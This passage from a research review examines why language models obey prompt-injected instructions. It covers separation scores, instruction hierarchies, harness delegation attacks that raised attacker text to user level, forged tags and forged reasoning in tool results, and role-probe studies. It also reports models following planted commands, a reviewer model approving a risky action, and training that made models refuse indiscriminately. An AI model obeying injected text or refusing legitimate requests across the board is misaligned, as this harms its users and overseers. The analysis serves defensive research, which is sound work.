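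The definition also identifies three stages at which a model can fail. It can miss an instruction that matters, resolve a conflict incorrectly, or resolve it correctly but act otherwise. These stages only partly match the competing explanations of why models obey. Kariyappa and Suh put two different errors, mistaking the source of an instruction and applying the wrong ranking, in the same stage. They also have no separate stage for a model that knows the ranking but doesn't care about it.

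### A score for separating instructions from data

An older definition keeps the line between instruction and data fixed. In 2024, Egor Zverev and colleagues proposed a separation score in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* They treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, one for the task and one for the data. They take a short extra command, called a probe, and put it with the task in one run and in the data in another. A model that keeps the two apart should carry out the probe in the first run and only process it as text in the second, so its outputs should differ. The score is the average size of that difference:

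sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *s* is the task, *d* the data and *x* the probe. *D* measures how far apart two output distributions are, and E is the average over many examples.

Since comparing whole distributions is difficult, they also define a version that needs only the answers. Each probe comes with a witness, a word that should appear in the answer only if the model carried out the probe. The practical score is

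sep = (examples where the witness appears with the probe in the task but not with the probe in the data) ÷ (examples where the witness appears with the probe in the task)

In an invented set of 100 examples, the task is to summarise a restaurant review, the probe asks for the capital of France and the witness is "Paris". One model produces the witness in 80 examples when the probe is in the task. In 20 of those 80, it also produces the witness when the probe is in the data, so its score is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. A second model produces the witness in only 10 examples when the probe is in the task, and in one of those it also does so when the probe is in the data. It scores 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9, even though it ignores most of what its user asks. Zverev and colleagues therefore also measure the share of examples in which a model carries out the probe when it is in the task, which here is 0.8 for the first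 model and 0.1 for the second.

The score is based on the assumption that a model should never act on a command in the data. It would penalise a model for answering the outsider's question in the ACME emails without the ban, even though the user wanted an answer. It also doesn't account for the stakes. A model that answers a stray question about France may well refuse to send a stranger a file of passwords, as the agent in the earlier worked example did when it couldn't track the source of a command. The probes are undisguised commands, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would resist an attack that imitates the user. A low score shows that a command's placement has too little effect on what the model does, but not whether the model misread the placement or noticed it and complied anyway.

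### When a model should obey text in a file

Coding agents often look for a file, usually called AGENTS.md, in which a project's owners keep standing instructions, such as which tests to run before saving a change. An agent that ignored these instructions would be frustrating to use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that popular coding agents already arrange such files in tiers. But the file contains a stranger's instructions if the user has just downloaded the project from someone they don't know.

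Under OpenAI's procedure, the file's authority depends on how its text reaches the model, not on the file's name. *When Context Gets Root* explains that the same text, by the same author, can arrive as tool output if the agent opens the file itself, or as a user-level or system-level instruction if the agent's software loads it automatically. The text has no authority of its own in the first case, but has user-level or system-level authority in the second.

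A better test is whether the user has accepted the file's instructions. A programmer working on an employer's project has normally accepted its conventions, whereas someone who asks for a security review of unfamiliar code has accepted nothing in it. But even that programmer, in accepting the project's rules on indentation, hasn't accepted an instruction for the agent to upload passwords.

A user who asks an agent to work through a to-do list gives the list some authority, and it would be absurd for the agent to refuse to act on it because it is data. But other people may be able to edit the list, so it can be unclear how much the user has delegated. OpenAI discusses a similar case, in which a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights.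 OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask for confirmation. A model that went ahead would most likely have misjudged how much the user had delegated or who had written those directions. It wouldn't have confused data with commands, since the user did tell it to follow the page.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* places this kind of judgement within the chain of command, which also covers instructions that leave details open. Agents have to fill these in themselves while limiting their side effects on the world. A model can't do this if it ignores every imperative it reads, because manuals, recipes and installation guides consist largely of imperatives. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit, and a page recommends a quick check that requires putting their social security number into a web address. The advice is relevant to the task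 and would help if honest, but OpenAI still counts following it as a violation because it could expose the number to whoever runs the site.

Written rules also have to cover messages from other agents. OpenAI gives no authority to the assistant's own messages and requires an agent that delegates work to keep its sub-agents within the limits its user agreed to. Anthropic lets an AI agent be a principal. When Claude delegates work to other copies of itself, it acts as their operator or user, and it should treat what they send back as information, not instructions. If an agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, which may be false. An agent told that the user has agreed to a large payment should therefore check before making it.

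If a user forwards a colleague's email and writes "please deal with this", the user has adopted the colleague's request, and the agent should carry it out within reasonable limits. If the agent comes across the same email while sorting the inbox, the user has not adopted the request. Drafting a reply for the user to review would be sensible, but sending the colleague a confidential file would not. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email thread, in which the user had approved only one of a colleague's two requests, falls between these cases. Zhang and colleagues find the same difficulty in group chats, where administrators, moderators and ordinary members may have different rights but all share the label "user".

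### More ranks, and software that assigns the wrong one

Zhang and colleagues propose to replace the few fixed ranks with as many as an application needs. The agent's software would attach a number to each instruction, and a general rule in the prompt would determine which number takes precedence when two instructions conflict. One message could then contain instructions of several ranks. System messages would still outrank user messages, and the numbers would settle conflicts between instructions in the same type of message.

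To test whether models can use such numbers, the researchers built 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. In the coding half, the model solves a programming problem while working out which of 12 style instructions to follow, on average six. Even strong models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed only about 40% of all the tasks, and scores fell as the number of ranks grew. When the researchers changed only the notation for the ranks, the performance of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by more than 8%.

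These results look worse than they are because a model passes a coding task only if it writes a working program and satisfies every winning instruction. If a model satisfied each of six instructions 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all six in 0.86⁶, or about 40%, of tasks. So a model that scores 40% may still handle most single conflicts correctly.

The failures suggest a problem of competence, because the models had every fact about authority they needed. None of the instructions were disguised, and the prompt gave both the rule and the rank of each instruction. But the conflicts were about matters like indentation and quotation marks, and a model that mixes up 12 style rules may have no trouble refusing a stranger who wants the user's passwords.

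Zhang and colleagues assume someone has already decided the ranks. A model could use their numbers to see that one line in a shared to-do list outranks another, but a developer would still have to write the rule that ranks the lines, and the software would have to identify who wrote each one.

Software often loses this information. *When Context Gets Root* examines six harnesses, the programs that assemble a coding agent's input and carry out its commands. When one agent delegates a job to another, the harness presents the job as a message from the user. In one test, a file in an attacker's project contained an instruction for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. GPT-5.5 read the server's code, saw what it did and refused. When the attacker instead got the agent to delegate the job, the second agent started the server.

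A separate model that reviews risky actions correctly rated the action as high risk but allowed it on the ground that "the user explicitly approved this exact action". Once a harness had raised the attacker's text to user level, attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time on average across the six harnesses and 13 kinds of damage. That figure excludes attempts in which the text never reached that level. Attacks that planted text in the standing instructions of a custom sub-agent succeeded in 80.3% of attempts. Saved goals and scheduled tasks could also turn a file's text into a user message.

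The second agent and the reviewer each saw a request under a genuine user tag and read the tag correctly, so their obedience isn't evidence of a drive to comply or of role confusion. The first agent is more at fault, because it passed on the job at an outsider's request. OpenAI's new instruction against getting around restrictions through delegation applies to that choice, but it can't correct the label. To do that, the harness would have to record where the text came from.

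### The confused deputy

Security researchers named this kind of fault the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it stored usage statistics. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the output file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

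Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that had installed it, and couldn't indicate which it was using when it opened a file. He recommended capabilities, unforgeable tokens that identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer who wanted output in a file would give the compiler a token for that file. A customer without a token for the billing records couldn't direct the compiler to them, and the compiler wouldn't need to work out what anyone intended.

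David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew on Hardy's idea of the confused deputy when he called language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Capabilities would have fixed Hardy's compiler, but David C expects developers to reduce the confusion in a model without ever eliminating it, so he advises limiting the model's privileges.

The comparison with Hardy's compiler explains the damage an injected instruction can do better than it explains why a model obeys it. The compiler had no beliefs about customers or bills and did what its programmers had written, so "confused" was a figure of speech. Limiting a language model's permissions reduces the damage whether or not the model is confused about who is asking, but it can't help much when the legitimate task needs the same permission as the attack. For example, an agent that answers a user's email must be able to send email,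 and that permission is often all an attacker needs.

### Whether the specification is at fault

Because the same email can be data in one context and a directive in another, one could argue that developers have asked models to respect a line that doesn't exist, and that the fault lies in the specification rather than the model. Hard cases give this argument some support. Neither "ignore tool output unless a principal delegates authority to it" nor "use good judgement" settles what to do with a project file from a half-trusted source, and the examples that developers add don't always help. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in OpenAI's Model Spec have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model what to do when a case is difficult. If a model guesses wrong about the project file, it makes little sense to blame its values or its competence, because its developer never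 decided who its principals were in that situation.

But many cases are clear even when the boundary is vague. In the Comet demonstration and in Ye and colleagues' experiment, the user had asked only for a summary, and the agent opened private email or uploaded secrets. These actions were wrong under OpenAI's rules, Anthropic's rules and Kariyappa and Suh's definition, and any user would object to them. Demonstrations like these are a biased sample of real attacks, because researchers choose cases that are obviously wrong. Still, an attacker after passwords or money usually needs the agent to do something its user would never have agreed to, so most serious attacks are clear cases too.

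Attackers can make a clear case look doubtful. For example, the emails that fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a forged message from the user. A better specification wouldn't have helped, because Claude was wrong about who had written the message. The second agent in the delegation attack also lacked this kind of information.

The specification is at fault in a smaller set of cases, where everyone knows who wrote the text but people still disagree about whether the agent should obey it. Experiments on why models obey injected instructions should avoid these cases by using correct tags, a user who has delegated nothing to the text, and a command that the model should ignore under every one of the standards. If the model still obeys, the fault is in the model and could be a failure of values, of competence or of knowing its principal.

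## Behavioural experiments with conflicting instructions

Researchers often test whose instructions a model follows by giving it two that conflict. For example, the system message might require a reply in English while the user asks for French, and a program can check which language the model used. They change one feature, such as an instruction's source, position, label, wording or claimed author, and keep everything else fixed. If the model then follows the other instruction, that feature affects its choice.

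Most injections let an agent obey both its user and the attacker, for example by summarising a web page and also sending a file to a stranger. In these experiments the two instructions exclude each other, so the model has to disobey one of them, and a drive to obey every instruction doesn't predict which. The experiments therefore test the competence and principal explanations much better than they test the values explanation.

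### Roles against social standing

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as at least 300 words against fewer than 50. They tested each pair both ways round, with one requirement in the system message and the other in the user's message, which made 1,200 test items. The six models, all from 2024, met a single requirement 75% to 91% of the time. When the two messages conflicted, they met only the system message's requirement in 10% to 46% of replies, depending on the model. Telling the models to always follow the system's requirement helped, but even GPT-4o, the best performer on short prompts, then reached only 64%.

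The researchers next put both requirements in one user message and attributed them to people or sources of different standing. The pairs were a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and a minority. The table gives the share of replies that followed the system message or the higher-standing source, out of those that met exactly one requirement.

| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
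|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social standing influences models more than the system and user roles do. That is true if influence means pushing the model towards the side that is supposed to win. If it means any change in the model's choices, the conclusion holds only for GPT-4o mini. Each requirement appeared equally often on both sides, so a model that ignored the arrangement would score about 50%. Qwen scored 14.4%, because moving a requirement from the system message to the user's message changed its choices a great deal in the wrong direction, and by more than any social cue did. Claude sided with the intern more often than with the executive.

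Preferring the executive also isn't a mistake, because a user who passes on both wishes in one message probably expects the executive's to win. An attacker needs the model to trust a claimed identity over a correct tag, and this experiment never tested that conflict. Claimed standing can mislead models in other settings, though. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave models wrong hints about medical questions, attributed to people with varying expertise, and found that the models relied on the source's credibility rather than the evidence.

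The replies in which a model mentioned the conflict are more useful for diagnosis. GPT-4o mentioned it 12% of the time and met only the user's requirement in 0.7% of those replies. Llama-3.1-70B mentioned it 20% of the time, but in those replies it followed the user (38%) more often than the system message (31%). Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o's pattern comes from OpenAI's hierarchy training. If so, GPT-4o had learned the rule but mostly failed to detect when it applied, which is a failure of competence. Llama detected the conflict but hadn't learned the rule, which fits the explanation that it didn't know its principal. This reading is tentative because the conflicts that a model mentions may be the easy ones.

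### Separating position, role and label

A system message comes before the user message, has a different tag, and usually reads like a policy. Qwen could therefore be following the user's instruction over the system message's only because it comes last.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios, reviewed them, and ran them on 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They counted reasoning on and reasoning off as separate configurations, which gave 26 configurations and 1,887,356 scored replies.

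In one trial, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, had to produce a data record, and five sources each specified a different style for the field names: the operator's policy, the project's configuration, the user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session. The model opened the configuration tool again and used the style specified in the tool result. Most of the rates below are shares of "decided" replies, meaning those that followed one of the competing instructions.

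Order had a large effect. When a user's instruction and a saved note shared one message, whichever came first won 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, the first won only 23% to 63% of the time. A model that didn't know the ranking of sources might sensibly assume that a later instruction replaces an earlier one. That would explain why the later message often won, but not why the earlier line won inside a single message.

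When the operator's policy came first, the Qwen 3 models followed it in 6% to 17% of conflicts, the Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models in 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the sources of these instructions, which probably accounts for much of the difference, although the families also differ in chat format. These figures exclude replies that followed neither instruction, and including them lowers the gpt-oss results to 35% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger.

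To isolate the effect of the role tag, Laddha and colleagues put the operator's policy either in the real system message or in user text labelled "operator policy". When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed it 88% of the time if it was in the system message and 54% to 63% if it was in labelled user text. The wording and order were the same, so gpt-oss must respond to the tag itself.

When the policy came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file, the real tag did worse than the label in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The prompt layout may explain this gap, so it is not clear evidence that models give less weight to the system role. The software also writes its tool descriptions into the system message, so the policy appeared beside them under the real tag but after them under the label. In formatting tasks, which offered no tools, no configuration showed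 the drop.

Reasoning helped Qwen models follow a ranking stated in the prompt. With two to six numbered priorities, Qwen3.5-122B followed the ranking in 76% of decided replies without reasoning and 95% with it. The models almost never told the user that instructions conflicted. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of decided replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged.

For the Qwen models, these results favour the competence explanation, since order and message boundaries should have little effect on a model that keeps track of its sources. The gpt-oss results suggest that training can make a model give the tag some weight. But all the instructions were short, harmless and undisguised, so the results may not apply to real attacks.

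### Shortcuts that pass for role separation

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how models pick up habits during training, such as going by order even when they have tags. In their experiments, the system message contained the only valid instructions. Everything in the user's message was data, so it had the same status as a web page.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could pass for a request. For example, the system message asked whether a question called for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The right response was "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question. Then they tested the model on hostile messages from online games, in which players try to extract a secret from the system message or make the model grant access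 without the password. The training examples contained no attacks, so the model couldn't have learned to recognise attacks from them.

| Share of attacks handled correctly | Before training | After training | After adding swapped examples | After adding a position gap instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf game: summarising the secret | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf game: overriding the rule | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
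| Tensor Trust game: extracting the prompt | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Tensor Trust game: forcing access | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

After the first round of training, the model seemed to separate roles, but it still obeyed a user message asking for a grammar check, a kind of task that had often appeared in the system message during training. Wang and colleagues then swapped the contents of the system and user messages. A model that followed the system message should have changed its answer, but the outputs stayed largely the same. The model had apparently learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions wherever they appear. Adding swapped training examples, in which the usual task appeared as user text that the model should ignore, produced the improvement in the third column of results.

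The improved model had learned another shortcut, which was to treat whatever stood closest to the start of the text as privileged and everything after it as roughly equal. When the researchers put a few general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", ahead of the main instruction in the system message, the model began to obey users again. Its accuracy on one simple attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Using blank filler instead of the remarks also weakened the instruction's effect, as did changing only the numbers that record each token's position.

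Wang and colleagues suspected that the tags gave too weak a signal, so they used position numbers to strengthen the difference between the system and user parts. Normally, if the last system token has position *k*, the first user token has position *k* + 1. Their method adds a gap *d*, which moves the first user token to *k* + 1 + *d*. With *k* = 8 and *d* = 512, the numbering jumps from 8 to 521, while the order within each part stays the same. They then trained the model with this numbering.

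On the original training data, the gap raised Llama's success rate at protecting its prompt in Tensor Trust from 33% to 62%, and that of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 70% to 92%. It helped less against attempts to force access, where Llama's rate rose from 33% to 37% and Gemma's from 37% to 50%. Training the tag tokens hardly helped. Llama's accuracy with ordinary passwords fell only from 98% to 96% or 97%, so the gap barely reduced usefulness.

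Swapped examples alone did better than the gap alone on three of the four attacks and equally well on the fourth. Wang and colleagues still prefer the gap, because developers who patch one shortcut at a time may never fix them all. Their strongest evidence is that, after training on the swapped examples, models with the gap held up better than the alternatives when extra text preceded the main instruction. This was true for every attack and in both model families.

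This study supports the competence explanation more firmly than the other studies do. Adding blank filler changed which instruction the model obeyed, even though filler gives a model no new reason to please a stranger and no new evidence about who is speaking. The finding may not carry over to released models, which are larger and have far more varied training. But it shows that a model can pass a battery of attacks without having learned to rely on the tags.

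### When the conflicting instruction comes from a tool

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) comes closer to the case of an agent reading a hostile page than experiments on formatting disputes between a system message and a user do. The benchmark, from the security company HiddenLayer, has 2,323 conflict scenarios and 365 controls without a conflict, which check that a model can do the task at all. In some scenarios, a user challenges a rule in the system message. In others, the user makes an innocent request and a tool returns text containing an instruction.

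Across 32 model configurations, each run five times, compliance with the higher-ranking source ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user's task over the tool output 69.6% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which follows the system message over the user will also resist injection. The 15-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the two sets of scenarios test partly different requirements.

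Several models resisted unauthorised tool actions more reliably than instructions to change the language or factual content of the answer. This fits the earlier prediction that obedience should fall more steeply with harm in a model that has lost track of the source than in a model driven to comply. It would also fit a model that doesn't know the rule and assumes a page is allowed to choose the language of a summary. Developers have probably also trained models hardest against dangerous actions, so these categories differ in training as well as in harm.

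McCauley and colleagues also varied how strongly the system message warned against trusting tool output, from no warning to a detailed description of prompt injection. The warnings helped some models, depending on how the tool delivered the instruction. Where a warning helped, it may have supplied a rule the model hadn't learned, or prompted the model to apply one it had. The benchmark results as a whole are evidence against a strong, indiscriminate drive to comply, but they don't show whether the failures came from a lack of competence or from not having learned the rule.

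### Better judgement or less willingness

If a model obeys fewer injected instructions after retraining, it may have become better at recognising them, or more reluctant to follow instructions in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates these changes. It treats the first as a change in *discriminability*, which is how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, and the second as a change in *response bias*, which is how readily they give one answer whatever the case.

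Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the method to refusals. *H*, the hit rate, is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and *FA*, the false-alarm rate, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discriminability *d′* and the response criterion *c* are then

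*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means a greater readiness to refuse.

A hypothetical model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of 0. After a change to its system prompt, it refuses 93% of unsafe requests. If it now also refuses 31% of safe requests, *d′* is still about 2 and *c* has dropped to about −0.5, so the model has only become more cautious. If it refuses 7% of safe requests instead, *d′* has risen to about 3, so the model has become better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones.

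Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. The models differed greatly in discriminability (*d′*), but the prompts mostly changed the criterion. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing, and was lower under the latter in all 13 models. At a *d′* of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse but didn't reliably improve discriminability.

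In this setting, the prompts changed the models' willingness much more than their competence. However, the experiment did not test injection, because the requests came from users, who are principals, and the models had to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones rather than a user's commands from a stranger's. The evidence on the strongest models is also limited, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for each open-weight model.

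To apply the method to injection, researchers could give a model the same command from its user and from a web page. *H* would be the share of commands it declines from the page, and *FA* the share it declines from the user. Wang and colleagues ran something similar as a preliminary test. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's hierarchy training, then gave it system prompts with instructions to refuse certain requests. They put an instruction to drop those limits either in the system message, where it had authority, or in the user's message, where it had none.

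| GPT-3.5 | Refuses when the user lifts the limits | Refuses when the system message lifts them | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% | 2.4 | −1.9 |
| After fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.4 | −2.6 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, with the usual small correction for rates near 100%. The fine-tuned model had become more inclined to refuse and much less sensitive to who had lifted the limits. The user's attempts alone don't show this, because both models handled them almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues suspect that such training teaches a model to react to suspicious phrases wherever they appear.

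The exact value of 0.4 means little, because it comes from comparing one non-refusal in 500 replies with four. Refusing was also a defensible response to a system message that set limits and then cancelled them. Even so, compliance with the system message fell sharply, from 26% to under 1%. The training made the model less willing to comply, but the result gives no evidence that it taught the model to recognise its principal.

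### Rejecting a command or passing over it

A model can also ignore an injected instruction for reasons unrelated to its source. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, uses "principled rejection" for cases where an agent recognises an instruction as illegitimate and declines it. In "incidental bypass", the agent doesn't act on the instruction because it has little to do with the task. For example, an agent looking up today's meetings may ignore a command to forward data without judging whether the command is legitimate.

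Rashidi planted instructions in the tool results of 20 office tasks. GPT-4o mini obeyed 60% of those in the first tool result, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. The rate fell mostly because the agent often finished its task before it reached the later results, not because it resisted the instructions. When the instruction was in the second result, the agent reached it in only 7 of the 20 runs and obeyed it in 4 of those.

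Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed. When the instruction was in the first tool result, Haiku answered 9 of the 20 tasks without calling any tool, so it couldn't have seen the attack. It called at least one tool in the other 11. The attack's success rate of zero therefore combines runs in which Haiku never saw the instruction with runs in which it may have rejected it or merely passed over it.

Rashidi admits that his data can't separate rejection from bypass, and his own example shows how hard that is. Haiku received an instruction to change someone's permissions and replied, "The audit is complete. No immediate action is required." Rashidi reads this as principled rejection. But he defines principled rejection as explicit recognition in the agent's reasoning, and this reply doesn't mention the instruction. The reply would look the same if Haiku had found the instruction irrelevant.

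*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, records recognition of an injection separately from the attack's outcome. In one run, the agent identified the injection in its written reasoning, and the judge scored the injection as recognised and rejected. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash issued commands that matched the framing of an injected instruction closely enough for the judge to call the run compromised, although an automatic check found no harmful change. Judged by the automatic check alone, the second run would have counted as a successful defence.

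A low attack success rate need not show that a model knows its principal. This matters most when attackers can choose when an instruction appears, because a model protected only by bypass will be vulnerable to one that looks like the next step in its task. In Rashidi's tests, an agent summarising a financial report obeyed a request to send it to a supposed regulator, while an agent drafting a thank-you email never obeyed a request to secretly copy in an outsider. However, he didn't independently vary how well the instructions fitted the task, and those that always failed also tended to ask for more drastic actions.

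If an instruction's fit with the task does matter, that favours the competence explanation, because a model that infers its task from everything it reads will be easiest to divert with something that resembles the task. Rashidi also found some support for the principal explanation. Instructions that claimed authority worked in 12 of 20 runs, compared with 5 of 20 for plain ones. But with so few runs the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.054), and instructions that claimed only to be helpful worked in 11.

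### Why output alone can't settle the matter

Ye and colleagues' warning about unchanged output applies to the test in which Wang and colleagues swapped the system and user messages. The model may have misread the sources of the messages, or read them correctly and disregarded them.

Signal detection theory doesn't remove the difficulty, since *d′* measures only the discrimination that shows in behaviour. An agent that couldn't distinguish its user from a web page would score near zero, and so would one that distinguished them perfectly but obeyed both for the same reasons. The first has a problem of competence or of recognising its principal, while the second has a problem of values or doesn't know that the source matters.

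A change in output shows more about what a model registers than the lack of one. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 dropped its refusals in 26% of replies when the system message lifted the limits and in none when the user did, so it must have registered some difference between the two messages, even if only their order. After fine-tuning, the gap almost vanished. The training may have stopped the model from registering where the instruction came from, or the model may still register the source but have learned to refuse regardless. The replies would be the same in both cases, so only a measurement of the model's internal representations, such as a role probe, could distinguish them.

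## Measurements inside the model of whether it misreads the source or disregards it

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state, and the model picks the next token using the hidden states from the last layer. Anyone who has the model's weights can read these numbers, or change them and see what the model does. The model has misread the source of a command in a web page if the command's hidden states resemble those for a user's message, and has disregarded the source if they resemble those for web text but the model obeys anyway.

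The usual instrument is a linear probe, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state into a probability. A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, which may not be what the researcher meant to measure.

### Role probes

In ordinary transcripts, text under the user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on transcripts could simply learn to spot questions and requests. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking passages of web text that weren't part of any conversation and wrapping each one in five different tags, for system, user, reasoning, answer and tool. The words were identical under every tag, so the probe could learn only the mark that the tag itself leaves on the hidden state. For a token with hidden state *h*, a probe of this kind gives role *r* the probability

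P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) ÷ Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

The weights *w* and *b* come from training, and the sum runs over all five roles. The researchers call a token's probability of being user text its "Userness". They call the corresponding probabilities for tool text and reasoning "Toolness" and "CoTness" (from "chain of thought").

Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the answers 5%. With no tags at all, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. Although the probe had learned only from tags, it was responding to style. They conclude that the model uses the same internal feature for "tagged as reasoning" and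 "sounds like reasoning", and that style affects this feature more than the tag does.

The test most similar to injection used 200 real conversations and four models. The researchers moved text written by users from user tags to tool tags, as if it had arrived in a web page. The text's Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, depending on the model, and its Toolness never passed 20%. From the early layers onward, style affected these scores more than the tag did.

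This is good evidence that user-like text pushes the hidden state far in the "user" direction. It is weaker evidence that the model has lost the tag, because the model could still record the tag in a part of the hidden state that the probe doesn't measure. One would also expect plain injected commands to work most of the time if text in a tool result registers as the user's, but in the earlier web-page test all but one of the models almost always ignored them.

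Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing role perception from attack memorisation. A model with role perception ignores a command in a web page because it recognises the page as tool output, whatever the wording. A model that has memorised attacks ignores the command because requests to upload secret files resemble attacks from its training. Both models pass a test made of familiar attacks, but only the first should withstand new attacks. They think current models mostly memorise, and they expect this to make models refuse legitimate uploads. A model that has learned to distrust text resembling its own reasoning must also doubt its real reasoning.

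### Whether confusion predicts obedience

The forged reasoning that made every agent more likely to send the file also worked in chat, where the researchers attached it to harmful requests. They changed the forgery in two ways to find out why. First, they replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The absurd version succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible one 63%, so the argument's plausibility had little effect. They also had a second model reword each forgery, keeping its argument but removing phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning, and success fell from 61% to 10%.

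The absurd justifications suggest that persuasiveness hardly mattered, although rewording might have made the text less persuasive as well as less familiar. The probe readings also changed as expected under role confusion. The forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded forgeries. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

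Because the user sent those messages, they are more relevant to refusals than to strangers' commands. To study agents, Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings for a single command to send out a file. Some framings explicitly attributed the command to the user, while others varied the layout or named another role. The researchers hid the framed commands in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and measured Userness only on the words of the command itself. Framings that named the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

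Telling the model that the user wrote the command could raise Userness and separately give the model a reason to obey. The researchers partly address this concern by showing that Userness still predicted success among framings that named the same role. But they didn't edit the hidden states directly, so Userness may only be a marker of whatever causes obedience.

The 2% figure is also relevant to the values explanation. The command and the harm were the same in every attempt, so a model driven to comply no matter who was asking should have obeyed about as often when it didn't register the command as the user's, but in those cases it almost never obeyed.

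The four probed models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. Linear probes also assume that each role corresponds to a direction in the hidden state. The method does help with the older question of why system messages become less effective as they grow longer. Tokens further from the start of the text registered less as system text, and inserting real system tags did not change this. Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern in the behaviour of the models they fine-tuned.

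### When the attacker's tag is real

If models relied entirely on style, a genuine tag would add little to an attack. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, tested this by changing how the model receives a forged tag while keeping its characters the same. Chat software writes a tag using a reserved token, which has its own entry in the model's vocabulary. The same characters can also reach the model as several ordinary word fragments. An attacker can type the characters into a web page, but which form the model receives depends on the server. Some services, including Anthropic's, turn typed tags into ordinary characters, while one common program for running open-weight models passes them on as reserved tokens.

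The researchers planted text in tool results. This text closed the tool's turn and opened a false system turn containing the attacker's instruction. Splitting a tag into fragments lengthens the input, so they compared the split version with one that kept the reserved tokens and had the same number of extra tokens added elsewhere. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the instruction called for a harmful action, with 400 cases per model.

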